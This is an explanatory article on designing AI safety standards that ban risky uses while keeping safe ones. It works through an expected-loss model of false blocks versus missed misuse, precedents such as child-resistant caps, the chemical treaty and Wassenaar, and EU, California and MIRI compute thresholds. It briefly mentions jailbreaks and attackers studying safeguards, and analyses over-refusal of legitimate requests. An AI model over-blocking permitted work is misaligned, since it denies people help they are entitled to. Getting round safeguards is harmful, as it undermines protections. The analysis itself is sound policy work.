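# Technical safety standards for AI that forbid risky activities while preserving safe capabilities

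## What a safety standard is and the two ways it can fail

A technical safety standard for AI is a published document that sets out what the maker or operator of an AI system must do, or what the system must achieve, to prevent serious harm. Carmakers, nuclear operators and manufacturers of medical equipment already work under such standards, but few exist for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Unlike a standard for brakes, a standard for these models has to deal with the fact that the same model, and often the same skill, is useful both to people who mean harm and to people who do not. A rule strict enough to stop a criminal may also stop a researcher who wants the same help for a good reason.

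### Standards, laws, company policies and benchmarks

Formally, a standard is a document, based on consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". The Croatian standards body HZN publishes this definition, and HL7 UK, a British group for health-data standards, attributes it to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

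Unlike a law passed by a legislature, a standard is not binding by itself. Kerry (2024) notes in *Small Yards, Big Tents* that the large international standards bodies work by voluntary consensus, and that their documents gain legal force only where governments adopt them. A company policy is written by the company itself, which can also change it alone. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, and cites a comparison in which the policies shared a rough structure but often differed in their terms and in how specific they were. Standards are routinely used to resolve differences of this kind.

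A benchmark is a test that produces a score. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of pictures on which researchers compared image-recognition systems. Nobody had to reach a particular score on it. A standard can adopt a benchmark and add what it lacks, such as a pass mark and a fixed procedure for running the test.

Voluntary standards become obligatory when someone with power over the developer cites them as a requirement. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung write in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that in the United States, industry experts usually converge on a practice, a private standards body turns it into a standard, and a regulation then cites that standard instead of spelling out the requirement. The European Union often passes a law in general terms first and leaves standards bodies to fill in the detail.

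Buyers can do much the same through contracts. Cihon reports that managers at the US Department of Defense may cite a standard in a request for proposals, write it into the contract, and judge the supplier's work against it. Following a standard can also protect a firm in a lawsuit or lower its insurance premiums. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that standards turn technical risks into financial ones that insurers, investors and buyers can price.

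O'Keefe and colleagues list several drawbacks of this arrangement. Industry employees fill many of the seats on standards committees, the process is slow, and a copy of the finished standard often costs hundreds of dollars. Industry's role on the committees matters most for a prohibition, because firms writing a rule about their own products bear the lost sales themselves, while most of the harm from misuse falls on other people.

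### Products, processes and management systems

Standards differ in what they regulate. A product standard describes the product itself, such as the dimensions of a shipping container or the protocol a laptop uses to join a Wi-Fi network. An AI example is IEEE 7001, which, according to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025), sets measurable and testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems. A process standard describes how people carry out work. One example is the car industry's ISO 26262, which covers functional safety over the life of a road vehicle. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) mentions it to show what frontier AI safety still lacks.

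Management-system standards regulate the organisation by requiring it to assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and correct its mistakes. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. Legal scholars have studied the same approach in public regulation under many names, and *Management-Based Regulation* lists "enforced self-regulation" among them.

A management-system standard governs how a company decides what to forbid, but leaves the decision to the company. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) calls ISO/IEC 42001 and related standards foundational but intentionally high-level, and says they do not specify how a system should block an unsafe action or at what point it should check for a human's approval. A company could therefore satisfy such a standard and still release a model that blocks far too little or far too much.

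### Prescriptive rules and performance rules

A prescriptive rule requires a particular method, while a performance rule requires a result and leaves the choice of method open. Lori Bennear and Cary Coglianese explain in *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review) that performance rules are appealing because each firm can look for the cheapest way to reach the required result and can adopt new methods without a change in the rule. In practice, the distinction is not sharp. The Mercatus Center quotes a 1988 remark by an American court that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring headlights.

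Child-resistant medicine bottles show both the appeal of performance rules and the trouble with them. The US Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 covers dangerous household substances and calls for packaging that small children find significantly difficult to open and that normal adults do not find difficult to use. A prescriptive rule would have named one type of cap, which an inspector could have checked by looking. The Act instead gives the regulator no power to prescribe a particular design, so makers may use any package that passes two tests, one with children and one with adults. According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*, the current tests require that at least 85 percent of the children fail to open the package in five minutes, that at least 80 percent fail in ten, and that at least 90 percent of the adults open it.

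The rule therefore requires one panel of people to test whether a package prevents the danger and another to test whether it preserves ordinary use. Manufacturers are free to invent new designs, but somebody has to run the tests. *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (Consumer Product Safety Commission, 1995) revised the procedure. Before the revision, the child test called for 200 children, working in pairs, with a demonstration halfway through. Manufacturers complained that a package close to the 90 percent threshold might pass one adult panel and fail the next. The Commission's staff designed a scheme to test up to 400 adults in doubtful cases, but the Commission dropped it after objections about the burden.

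The choice of adults for the test panel mattered even more. Before the revision they were all between 18 and 45, yet between 22 and 64 percent of 800 people in that age range, depending on the type of package, had difficulty with child-resistant caps that had passed the test. In a survey of about 3,000 consumers, 313 had left a child-resistant cap off, and 42 percent of those said they did so because it was difficult to use. In a study of about 2,000 accidental drug ingestions by children, 18 percent of the reclosable containers had caps that were already off or loose. The Consumer Product Safety Commission concluded that packages that were easier for adults to use would lead to fewer child poisonings, and replaced the panel with adults aged 50 to 70.

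In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), Coglianese says that regulators began with child resistance alone and added adult access years later. The 1995 rule, however, shows that an adult test was already in force and that its panel was too young. He is still right that firms build to the test and are free to sacrifice whatever it omits. Some also cheat, as Volkswagen did for seven years under American emissions limits. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Coglianese argues that performance rules work badly, especially where regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor the performance they want.

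All three conditions are hard for AI safeguards to meet. People who want to misuse a model can study its safeguards beforehand and post instructions for getting around them, while a panel of four-year-olds does neither with the cap. A test result from March may be a poor guide to how well a safeguard works in June.

### Two kinds of error and what they cost

The bottle cap works because children and adults differ in a way that the cap's design can use. Many dangerous abilities of AI models are dual-use, meaning that they serve both harmful and legitimate purposes, and they offer no such difference between users. For example, a defender looks for flaws in software to repair them, while an attacker looks for the same flaws to break in. Both may give the same model the same code and ask the same question, and a correct answer is equally useful to both. The differences between them, such as who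 owns the code, whether the owner agreed to the search, and what they do with the answer, lie mostly outside the request.

A safeguard, which is any technical or procedural measure that prevents misuse or unintended harmful action, can therefore go wrong in two ways. Missed misuse is a risky activity that the safeguard fails to stop. A false block is a safe activity that it stops by mistake. The expected loss per act combines the two:

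L = p·H·(1−d) + (1−p)·B·f

Here p is the share of activity that is risky, d is the detection rate (the fraction of risky acts that the safeguard stops), and H is the harm from one miss. The fraction of safe acts that the safeguard blocks is f, and B is the value lost in one false block. The first term is the harm from risky acts that the safeguard misses, and the second is the value lost to false blocks.

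A rule for single acts follows. Suppose that, on everything the safeguard can observe, an act has probability q of being risky. Letting it through costs q·H on average, and blocking it costs (1−q)·B. Blocking is cheaper when q·H > (1−q)·B. Dividing both sides by (1−q)·H gives

q/(1−q) > B/H

The left side is the odds that the act is risky. If a miss does a thousand times as much damage as a false block, the safeguard should stop any act with odds above one in a thousand, including many that are almost certainly innocent. Since L is the average damage over all acts, applying the rule to every act gives the lowest L that the available information allows.

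An example with invented figures shows how much depends on H. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are risky, and we count losses in units of B. A lenient filter catches 90 percent of the risky requests and blocks 1 percent of the safe ones. A strict filter catches 99 percent and blocks 10 percent.

| Total loss per 100,000 requests | H = 500 | H = 5,000 | H = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 50,000 | 500,000 | 10,000,000 |
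| Lenient filter | 5,999 | 50,999 | 1,000,999 |
| Strict filter | 10,490 | 14,990 | 109,990 |
| Block everything | 99,900 | 99,900 | 99,900 |

The lenient filter is best when a miss is moderately harmful, the strict filter is best when a miss is ten times worse, and a complete ban is best at the far right, where a miss is more harmful still. Two people can agree on how well a filter works and still want opposite rules because they disagree about H, the harm of a miss. Even the lenient filter stops 999 safe requests to catch 90 risky ones, because risky requests are so rare.

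Moving from the lenient filter to the strict one reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Avoiding this trade-off requires better selectivity, which means stopping more risky activity for a given loss of safe activity. A filter that caught 99 percent of the risky requests and blocked 1 percent of the safe ones would lower the best figure in the middle column from 14,990 to 5,999.

The formula is a simplification because it treats d and f as separate quantities, when one can affect the other. Medicine caps that were hard to open led adults to leave the bottles open, so false blocks caused missed misuse. Users whom an AI model's filter keeps refusing may likewise move to a model with no filter. The quantities are also hard to estimate. Nobody observes p directly, d will fall as attackers adapt, and for the worst outcomes H is little better than a guess.

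### Cihon's early case for AI safety standards

Peter Cihon, then a research affiliate at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argued in 2019 that international AI standards could spread good practice, help rival laboratories and states trust one another, and make development more efficient. He sketched two standards that did not yet exist. The first was a safety process standard, which might begin as a checklist. Before starting a project, researchers would record a precise specification, the steps they had taken to make the system robust, and their methods of assurance. Later versions could sort projects by risk and require outside certification, perhaps with real-time monitoring of large-scale computer use. The second was a common way of measuring what AI systems can do, so that developers and governments could compare how dangerous the systems were.

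Cihon acknowledged that standards have limits. Some need little enforcement, because a phone that follows the common protocol can call more people. Safety standards are more like pollution standards: the firm pays and others benefit, so each firm has a reason to cheat unless somebody enforces the rule. Cihon compared them to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. By 2017 it had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries, at a cost that could exceed $100,000 per facility, but it had not solved the world's larger environmental problems. Market pressure to follow a standard is also weaker the further an activity is from a sale, and standards for fundamental research had no precedent. A standard for measuring capabilities would also have to wait for the science it depended on.

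Cihon also found that the leading AI laboratories were largely absent from this work. Of these, only Google and Microsoft sat on the American committee that feeds into the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, and none sat on the British equivalent. He also reported very few volunteers from leading organisations in IEEE's AI working groups, based on observing one group and interviewing the chair of another. He thought the laboratories had the expertise and money but lacked up-to-date information about the committees and the know-how to influence them. These findings describe early 2019, before any company had a frontier model in today's sense.

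The costs in his report are mainly those of certification and compliance. He left open how much harmless activity a safety standard might block. In a later comment under the essay by O'Keefe and colleagues, he added that standards have difficulty influencing the leading firms. Standards usually spread good practice from those firms to everyone else. This is a serious difficulty for frontier AI, because a prohibition aimed at the most capable models would have to restrain the firms whose practices standards normally copy.

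## Writing the prohibition

Anyone drafting a prohibition has to decide what to forbid. A rule against cyberattacks could forbid particular kinds of malicious software, writing attack code, the purpose of breaking into somebody else's computer, releasing a model that can carry out such attacks, or the resulting damage. Each choice requires an inspector to find different evidence and leads to a different mix of wrongly blocked uses and undetected misuse.

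| Subject of the rule | Evidence of a breach | Safe acts caught by mistake | Risky acts that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed item | The item itself, compared with the list | Defenders studying the item or practising against it | Anything new or slightly altered |
| Activity | Records that somebody did it | The same activity done for a good reason | The same harm reached by another route |
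| Purpose | Messages, customers, targets, quantities | Innocent people who cannot show what they intend | Misuse by people who lie convincingly |
| Capability | A test of what the system can do | Every harmless use of the same skill | Harm done with weaker systems, and abilities that the testers failed to find |
| Outcome | The damage, and proof of its cause | Careful work that went wrong by accident | Failed attempts, and damage that nobody traces |

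A list is the easiest of these to enforce and the easiest to get around. An outcome rule takes effect only after the harm, which may be acceptable for a stolen password but not for an epidemic. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* explains that the wording has to be broad enough to cover variants of the targeted product but specific enough to exclude other products. Most real prohibitions combine two or more of the five.

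### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a purpose rule with a list. Poisonous chemicals have so many uses in farming, medicine and manufacturing that the treaty's drafters could not ban them outright. Their solution, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, is in Article II of the text published by the OPCW, the organisation that oversees the treaty. It works in four steps.

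The treaty starts by defining a toxic chemical very broadly, as any chemical whose action on living things can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, regardless of its origin or how it is made. It treats precursors, the ingredients of such chemicals, in the same way. Because the definition doesn't rely on a list, it also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet.

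The next step is to limit the prohibition by purpose. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, toxic chemicals count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The treaty allows four groups of purposes: peaceful ones such as industry, agriculture, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on poisoning as a method of warfare; and law enforcement, including riot control.

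Third, the types and quantities of the chemicals must be consistent with the purpose. If a pesticide manufacturer and a medical laboratory each hold ten tonnes of the same poison, the manufacturer can justify its stock by its sales, but the laboratory, whose experiments use a few grams a year, cannot. An inspector can see the mismatch without knowing what anyone at the laboratory intends.

Finally, the treaty's Schedules list chemicals that governments have selected for verification. Listed chemicals are checked more closely, but the ban is not limited to them, and an unlisted poison intended for an attack is still a chemical weapon. The treaty also sets numerical limits that spare ordinary manufacturers. For example, a plant that produces a listed chemical as an unavoidable by-product does not count as a weapons facility if the chemical makes up no more than 3 percent of the total product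 and the plant is subject to declaration and inspection.

Unlike a list, the criterion can prohibit a chemical for one purpose and allow it for another, as it does with tear gas. The treaty defines a riot control agent as an unlisted chemical that rapidly causes irritation or disabling effects which soon wear off. Police may use such agents, but under Article I, in the English text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry, states undertake not to use them as a method of warfare.

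However, the criterion depends on physical evidence. Chemical warfare takes large stocks, which are hard to justify by a permitted purpose. A program that breaks into a computer is a small file, and one copy can do as much damage as a thousand. A drafter of AI rules can therefore copy the structure of Article II, but will find it harder to get the kind of evidence it relies on.

### The 2013 control on intrusion software

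The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2013) that coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. It cannot bind its members, and its controls require exporters to get a licence rather than banning the export. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) recounts how the Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were using commercial Western software to spy on dissidents. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the other members to add "intrusion software" to the control list.

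To meet the definition, software had to be specially designed or modified to escape monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections. It also had to either extract or change data, or modify the "standard execution path" of a program so that the program would carry out instructions from outside. The members controlled the equipment and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. The apparent aim was to let researchers keep exchanging samples of malicious code while restricting the products that companies sold to secret police.

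Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) showed in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security Research ...* that the definition of intrusion software described techniques used throughout software engineering. Microsoft's Detours library changes how other programs run, and engineers use it to repair, monitor and debug them. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by modifying the operating system's execution path. Researchers were also developing tools that generate attacks automatically, to identify which flaws most needed repair. The exemption for samples helped them little, because by then researchers worked together by exchanging tools and methods, which the Arrangement's members had controlled.

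A later note, *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (Bratus, 2015), made a more basic objection. The drafters had tried to describe a technical capability without reference to anyone's intentions. But nothing in a program's code marks one path of execution as standard. The standard path is the one the programmers intended, and computer science has no general way to recover their intent. Some features lie almost forgotten for twenty years until an attacker uses them. The definition therefore depended on the wrong person's intent, that of the programmers who wrote the attacked program. Under the chemical treaty, an inspector instead considers what the holder of the poison means to do with it. A defender's security patch can depart from what the original programmers intended as much as an attack does.

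The American attempt to implement the control made matters worse. In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, proposed a new rule. According to Hinck, it would have required export licences for commercial products that test a network's defences, and potentially for any exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) sent abroad or shared with a foreign national. It made no exception for security research. The bureau's *Information Security Controls* (2021) records almost 300 comments, which mainly complained that the entries covered more than anyone had intended, placed a heavy licensing burden on legitimate trade, and could cripple research. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who served as a technical expert in the later negotiations, wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*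 that export paperwork could, for example, have delayed the response to the WannaCry worm by days or weeks.

The United States withdrew the proposal and failed in 2016 to persuade the other members to narrow the text. In December 2017 they agreed to three changes:

- For hardware and software, the control now covers tools for "command and control" of intrusion software, in place of the looser wording about operating or communicating with it.
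- The control on technology no longer applies to exchanges for vulnerability disclosure (telling the people responsible about a flaw) or for responding to a cyber incident.
- Products limited to basic software updates and upgrades are exempt.

The members kept the definition. Hinck points out that the new exemptions protect two activities, and that it was unclear how they applied to legitimate security tools used for anything else.

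The Bureau put the control into American law from January 2022, with a licence exception that covers most destinations. The exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against an information system without permission from its owner or operator. This condition added a test of purpose to the American rule, more than eight years after the members had tried to define the danger by technique alone.

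The Bureau also estimated the narrower rule's burden on exporters. Exporters had made 980 shipments in 2020 under the existing categories that the rule touched, worth about $39 million. Of these, 120 would now need a licence, which is 12 percent of the shipments but only 5 percent of their value. The Bureau had no shipment records for the new entries on intrusion tools. There is even less evidence of the rule's benefits. A licensing rule stops a sale only if the exporter applies and the government refuses. The EU had controlled intrusion software since 2015, and Hinck mentions continuing revelations that European companies had sold surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators.

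Bratus and colleagues had instead proposed controlling software designed to send out data that it did not create, without informed permission from the data's creator or from a user or administrator of the system. Spying requires the spy to receive the data, so this wording covers spyware but not firewalls or debuggers. It would not cover software that destroys data without copying it, though the members' original concern was surveillance.

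### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, lists prohibited practices. The Act is a law, not a standard, but its drafters faced the same choices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows how differently they worded the bans. The ban on building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV applies to an activity and has no exception. The ban on manipulative techniques covers systems whose objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour, but only where this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

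Other bans have exceptions based on purpose. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use live remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, in public spaces unless they strictly need it to search for missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, they may use it only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person.

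The newest prohibitions are the most instructive for a drafter who wants to preserve capabilities. In July 2026 the EU added bans on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps and AI systems generating* such material, they apply from 2 December 2026. Almost any capable image model could produce these pictures, so a ban on the capability would have removed image models in general from the market. The drafters instead prohibited a provider from marketing a system in two cases:

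- The provider intends the system to produce the forbidden material.
- The material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that takes no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

For those who deploy a system, only purpose matters. They break the rule if they use it in order to make the material.

The recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), describe what the bans should not cover. Providers may continue developing the technical ability to generate images. A deployer who produces forbidden material by accident, or who uses a badly protected system for something lawful, does not breach the bans. The ban on intimate images excludes cartoonish figures, medical simulations made with consent, and edits that only brighten an existing picture. Authorised testers may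 try to make a system produce child abuse material to check that it complies.

In April 2026, before the text was final, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) warned that such a ban could go too far, particularly for open-source AI. It argued that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable for misuse by third parties or for jailbreaks, which get round a model's safeguards. The final version partly addresses this concern by protecting providers that have reasonable safeguards. What counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the provider released the system, including whether it was open source. Jailbreaks can still count against a provider if they were foreseeable and took no significant technical modification.

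What the law prohibits now depends almost entirely on the words "reasonable and adequate". Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The law sets no figure for "sufficiently", though a technical standard could supply one. The American rule on medicine bottles, by contrast, has one pass mark for children and another for adults.

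### Red lines and conditions

Proposals for AI red lines seek a short list of things that AI must never do. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight others, separates unacceptable uses by people from unacceptable behaviour by AI systems, which remains forbidden even when a person asks for it. The article gives three criteria for a good red line. The line should be clear, meaning well defined and measurable. Violating it should be obviously unacceptable and cause severe harm. It should also be universal, applying the same way across contexts, places and times.

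Russell and his colleagues list nine candidate prohibitions without endorsing any of them as regulation, and they admit that some fail their own tests. Laws on defamation and discrimination differ between legal systems, so prohibitions on them are not universal. "Advising on weapons of mass destruction" is surely unacceptable but hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and existing knowledge. "No breaking into computer systems" meets the tests better. The article explains it as a ban on unauthorised access, so the same rule can apply everywhere and still allow dual-use activities when the system's owner permits them, although applying it requires finding out whether the owner agreed.

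A red line is permanent, whereas many other AI proposals take the form "must not do x until y". For example, a proposal might bar a developer from releasing a model until outside testers have examined it. Companies' if-then commitments, which require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability, have this structure. Export licences have it too, as does the EU's rule on image models in effect, since a provider may sell a capable system once adequate safeguards are in place.

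This form suits a standard meant to preserve capabilities, because the ban can end. Its selectivity depends on y. If y is a document the developer writes for itself, the rule stops very little. If nobody knows how to achieve y, the ban is in effect permanent. Delay can also be a false block. For example, a licence to share an analysis of WannaCry would have been little use to defenders a month after the worm had spread.

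### One clause in three versions

The effect of wording is easiest to see in a single invented clause on help with cyberattacks.

- **Broad:** The model shall not supply code or instructions that could help anyone enter a computer system or defeat its protections.
- **Narrow:** The model shall not write ransomware (programs that lock a victim's files and demand payment) or programs that spread themselves between computers.
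- **Purpose-based:** The model shall not help anyone read, alter or disable a computer system where the request or its context gives reason to believe that the owner has not agreed. Help for a permitted purpose shall match that purpose in kind and extent.

The purpose-based version takes its first sentence from the American licence exception and its second from the chemical treaty's test of types and quantities. Here is how each version handles the same four requests:

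| Request | Broad | Narrow | Purpose-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital's security team wants imitation ransomware for an isolated test machine, to rehearse recovery | False block | False block | Allows |
| A hired tester wants a working attack on a known flaw in a client's mail server, and truthfully says that the client agreed | False block | Allows | Allows |
| An intruder sends the same words as the tester, falsely | Blocks | Missed misuse | Missed misuse |
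| A dismissed employee wants to get into his former employer's mail server without anyone there knowing | Blocks | Missed misuse | Blocks |

The broad version repeats the Wassenaar mistake of forbidding a technique because of one of its uses. The narrow version does badly on these four requests, but they were hand-picked and don't show how often each kind arises. The narrow version would permit almost all ordinary programming and security work, and it is the only version under which an inspector could usually establish a breach by reading the model's output.

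The wording of a prohibition cannot separate the tester from the intruder, because the model receives the same words from both, but it can set how much suspicion justifies a refusal. If "reason to believe" means more likely than not, the purpose-based clause stops a request only when the chance that it is risky exceeds 50%. By the expected-loss rule, that threshold is correct only if allowing a risky request does no more harm than blocking a safe one. The threshold may be close enough for a prank on a school website, but it is far too lenient for an attack on a power grid.

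Under the chemical treaty, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, whereas the purpose-based clause permits help unless something looks wrong. A drafter could reverse the clause's default with the conditional form: the model shall not supply a working attack until the user has shown that the system's owner agreed. The intruder would then have to forge the proof, and the tester would get the same help after a short delay to check identity and permission. Independent researchers would lose the most, since they often look for flaws in other companies' products without asking first. That loss is easier to justify for attacks on a power grid than for every request about a mail server.

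The words "in kind and extent" help a little with the intruder. A tester hired to examine one mail server does not need a version that tries ten thousand addresses, so a request for one would contradict the stated purpose, much as the laboratory's request for ten tonnes of poison would. But the words do not help against an intruder who is after a single server, because that intruder needs nothing more than the tester does.

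## Thresholds of computing power and capability

Requiring users to prove that a system's owner agreed to an attack is worthwhile only if the model could help with the attack. For a student's small chatbot that cannot write working attack code, every request the rule blocked would be a false block, and the student would also have to pay for the identity checks. H in the expected-loss formula is close to zero for such a model, so it is best to have no safeguard.

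A standard needs a trigger, a condition that determines when the stricter requirements apply to a model or its developer. A badly chosen trigger does more damage than a mistake about a single request, because it leaves a dangerous model without safeguards or burdens every user of a harmless one. Lawmakers have mostly chosen a compute threshold, a stated amount of training computation. Companies prefer a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability. A developer can work out the amount of computation before training starts, but testers can confirm an ability only once some version of the model exists.

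### Counting the computation

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by running large amounts of data through it. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discuss two ways to estimate the total. One works from the size of the model:

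C ≈ 6·N·D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training data. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust that parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6.3×10^24 FLOP to train.

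The other method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they actually reach, and the running time. If ten thousand chips can each do 10^15 operations a second and run at 40 percent of that speed for 30 days, they do about 1.04×10^25 operations. At 38 percent, the total would be about 9.8×10^24. The EU's threshold lies between these figures, so an honest disagreement over one measurement could decide whether extra duties apply. The formula based on parameters is also awkward for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. Erben and colleagues see a need for standardised methods, and developing them would be a modest and useful job for a standards body.

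Lawmakers also have to decide which computation counts towards a threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The European Commission's guidelines also cover copies made by distilling a large model (training a small one to imitate it) or quantising it (storing its parameters less precisely). The copy's total includes the computation that went into the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Otherwise a company could train a huge model, release only a small distilled copy, and count only the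 computation used to make the copy.

A company that significantly modifies somebody else's model can become responsible for it as a provider. The rough test, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

### The thresholds in current law

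Under the EU AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission may also designate other models, according to its July 2025 guidelines (copy on PPC Land, 2025), and a developer may contest the presumption. Officials can therefore correct errors in either direction, but only one model at a time. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the rules for general-purpose models in effect, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

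California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and *Landmark laws for AI transparency* mentions a further condition, annual revenue above $500 million. The reason, according to a California Legislature analysis written before the governor signed the bill, is that the bill was meant for well-resourced companies at the frontier, which were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

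The exact number of models above each threshold is unknown because many developers do not publish the computation they used. Every model above California's threshold is also above the EU's. Two well-known open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, fall below both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of about 4×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and 5×10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

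Crossing either threshold brings duties such as documenting safety practices and reporting incidents, but not a ban. The developer of a harmless model that crosses one must spend staff time on these duties, but the model's users lose little. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) calls training compute an "initial filter" for finding models that may pose a high risk, which is the role many researchers have in mind for such thresholds. A crude measure may be good enough for that purpose.

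### How a fixed threshold wears out

The computation needed for a given ability falls as researchers improve their algorithms and data. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate of threefold a year. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, an ability that takes C₀ today will take, after t years,

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

The table applies this to an ability that now takes exactly 10^25 FLOP. The sixfold column uses an assumed rate to show how much the results depend on it.

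| Years from now | FLOP needed at threefold a year | FLOP needed at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3×10^24 | 1.7×10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1×10^24 | 2.8×10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7×10^23 | 4.6×10^22 |

Suppose the computation needed for an ability falls by a factor of three each year. Two years after a model with that ability first reaches the EU's threshold, a developer could reproduce the ability with a ninth of the computation. If the yearly factor is six, a thirty-sixth would be enough. Both amounts are far below the threshold. The tenfold gap between the two laws' thresholds equals about 2.1 years of progress at the slower rate and 1.3 years at the faster one. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

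Regulators could lower the threshold every year to keep pace, but because smaller training runs are cheaper, each cut would bring in more of the small developers and universities that the threshold was meant to exempt. A fixed threshold would keep them exempt but miss a growing number of capable models. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a legislative finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

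Computation after training also weakens the link between FLOP and danger, because a reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and a user can request many attempts and keep the best. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, advances in reasoning can produce new abilities with less training than earlier methods needed.

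*International Agreements on AI Safety* records disagreement among researchers over whether thresholds should also count the computation used to run a model. Producing one token takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each take 2×10^18 FLOP, which is one five-millionth of the EU threshold of 10^25. One attacker's heavy use would therefore fall far below the threshold. Five million users each making that many attempts would reach it, but that total would measure how popular the model is.

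### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligent AI, if anyone builds it with methods like today's, to cause human extinction. Their draft agreement has the strictest limits of the proposals here. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that enforced three bands:

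| Computation for a new training run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring, with approved methods only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |

Further training of an existing model would be capped separately at 10^23 FLOP. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100s provide outside monitored facilities. H100s are Nvidia AI chips, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

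The chip limit reinforces the training limits by slowing secret training. If an H100 does about 10^15 operations a second and runs at half speed, 16 of them reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks but need four years to reach 10^24, which is far too slow for a secret project today. But if training became three times as efficient each year, after two years the same capability would take about 1.1×10^23 FLOP, which the 16 chips could perform in a little over five months. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that makes general AI more capable. They call this controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that ordinary home computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous.

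The draft preserves some safe activity. People could keep using existing models, and the draft explicitly exempts application-specific systems, such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would monitor medium-sized training runs instead of stopping them. But nobody could train a new general model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, even a harmless one, and Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement gives up beneficial capabilities.

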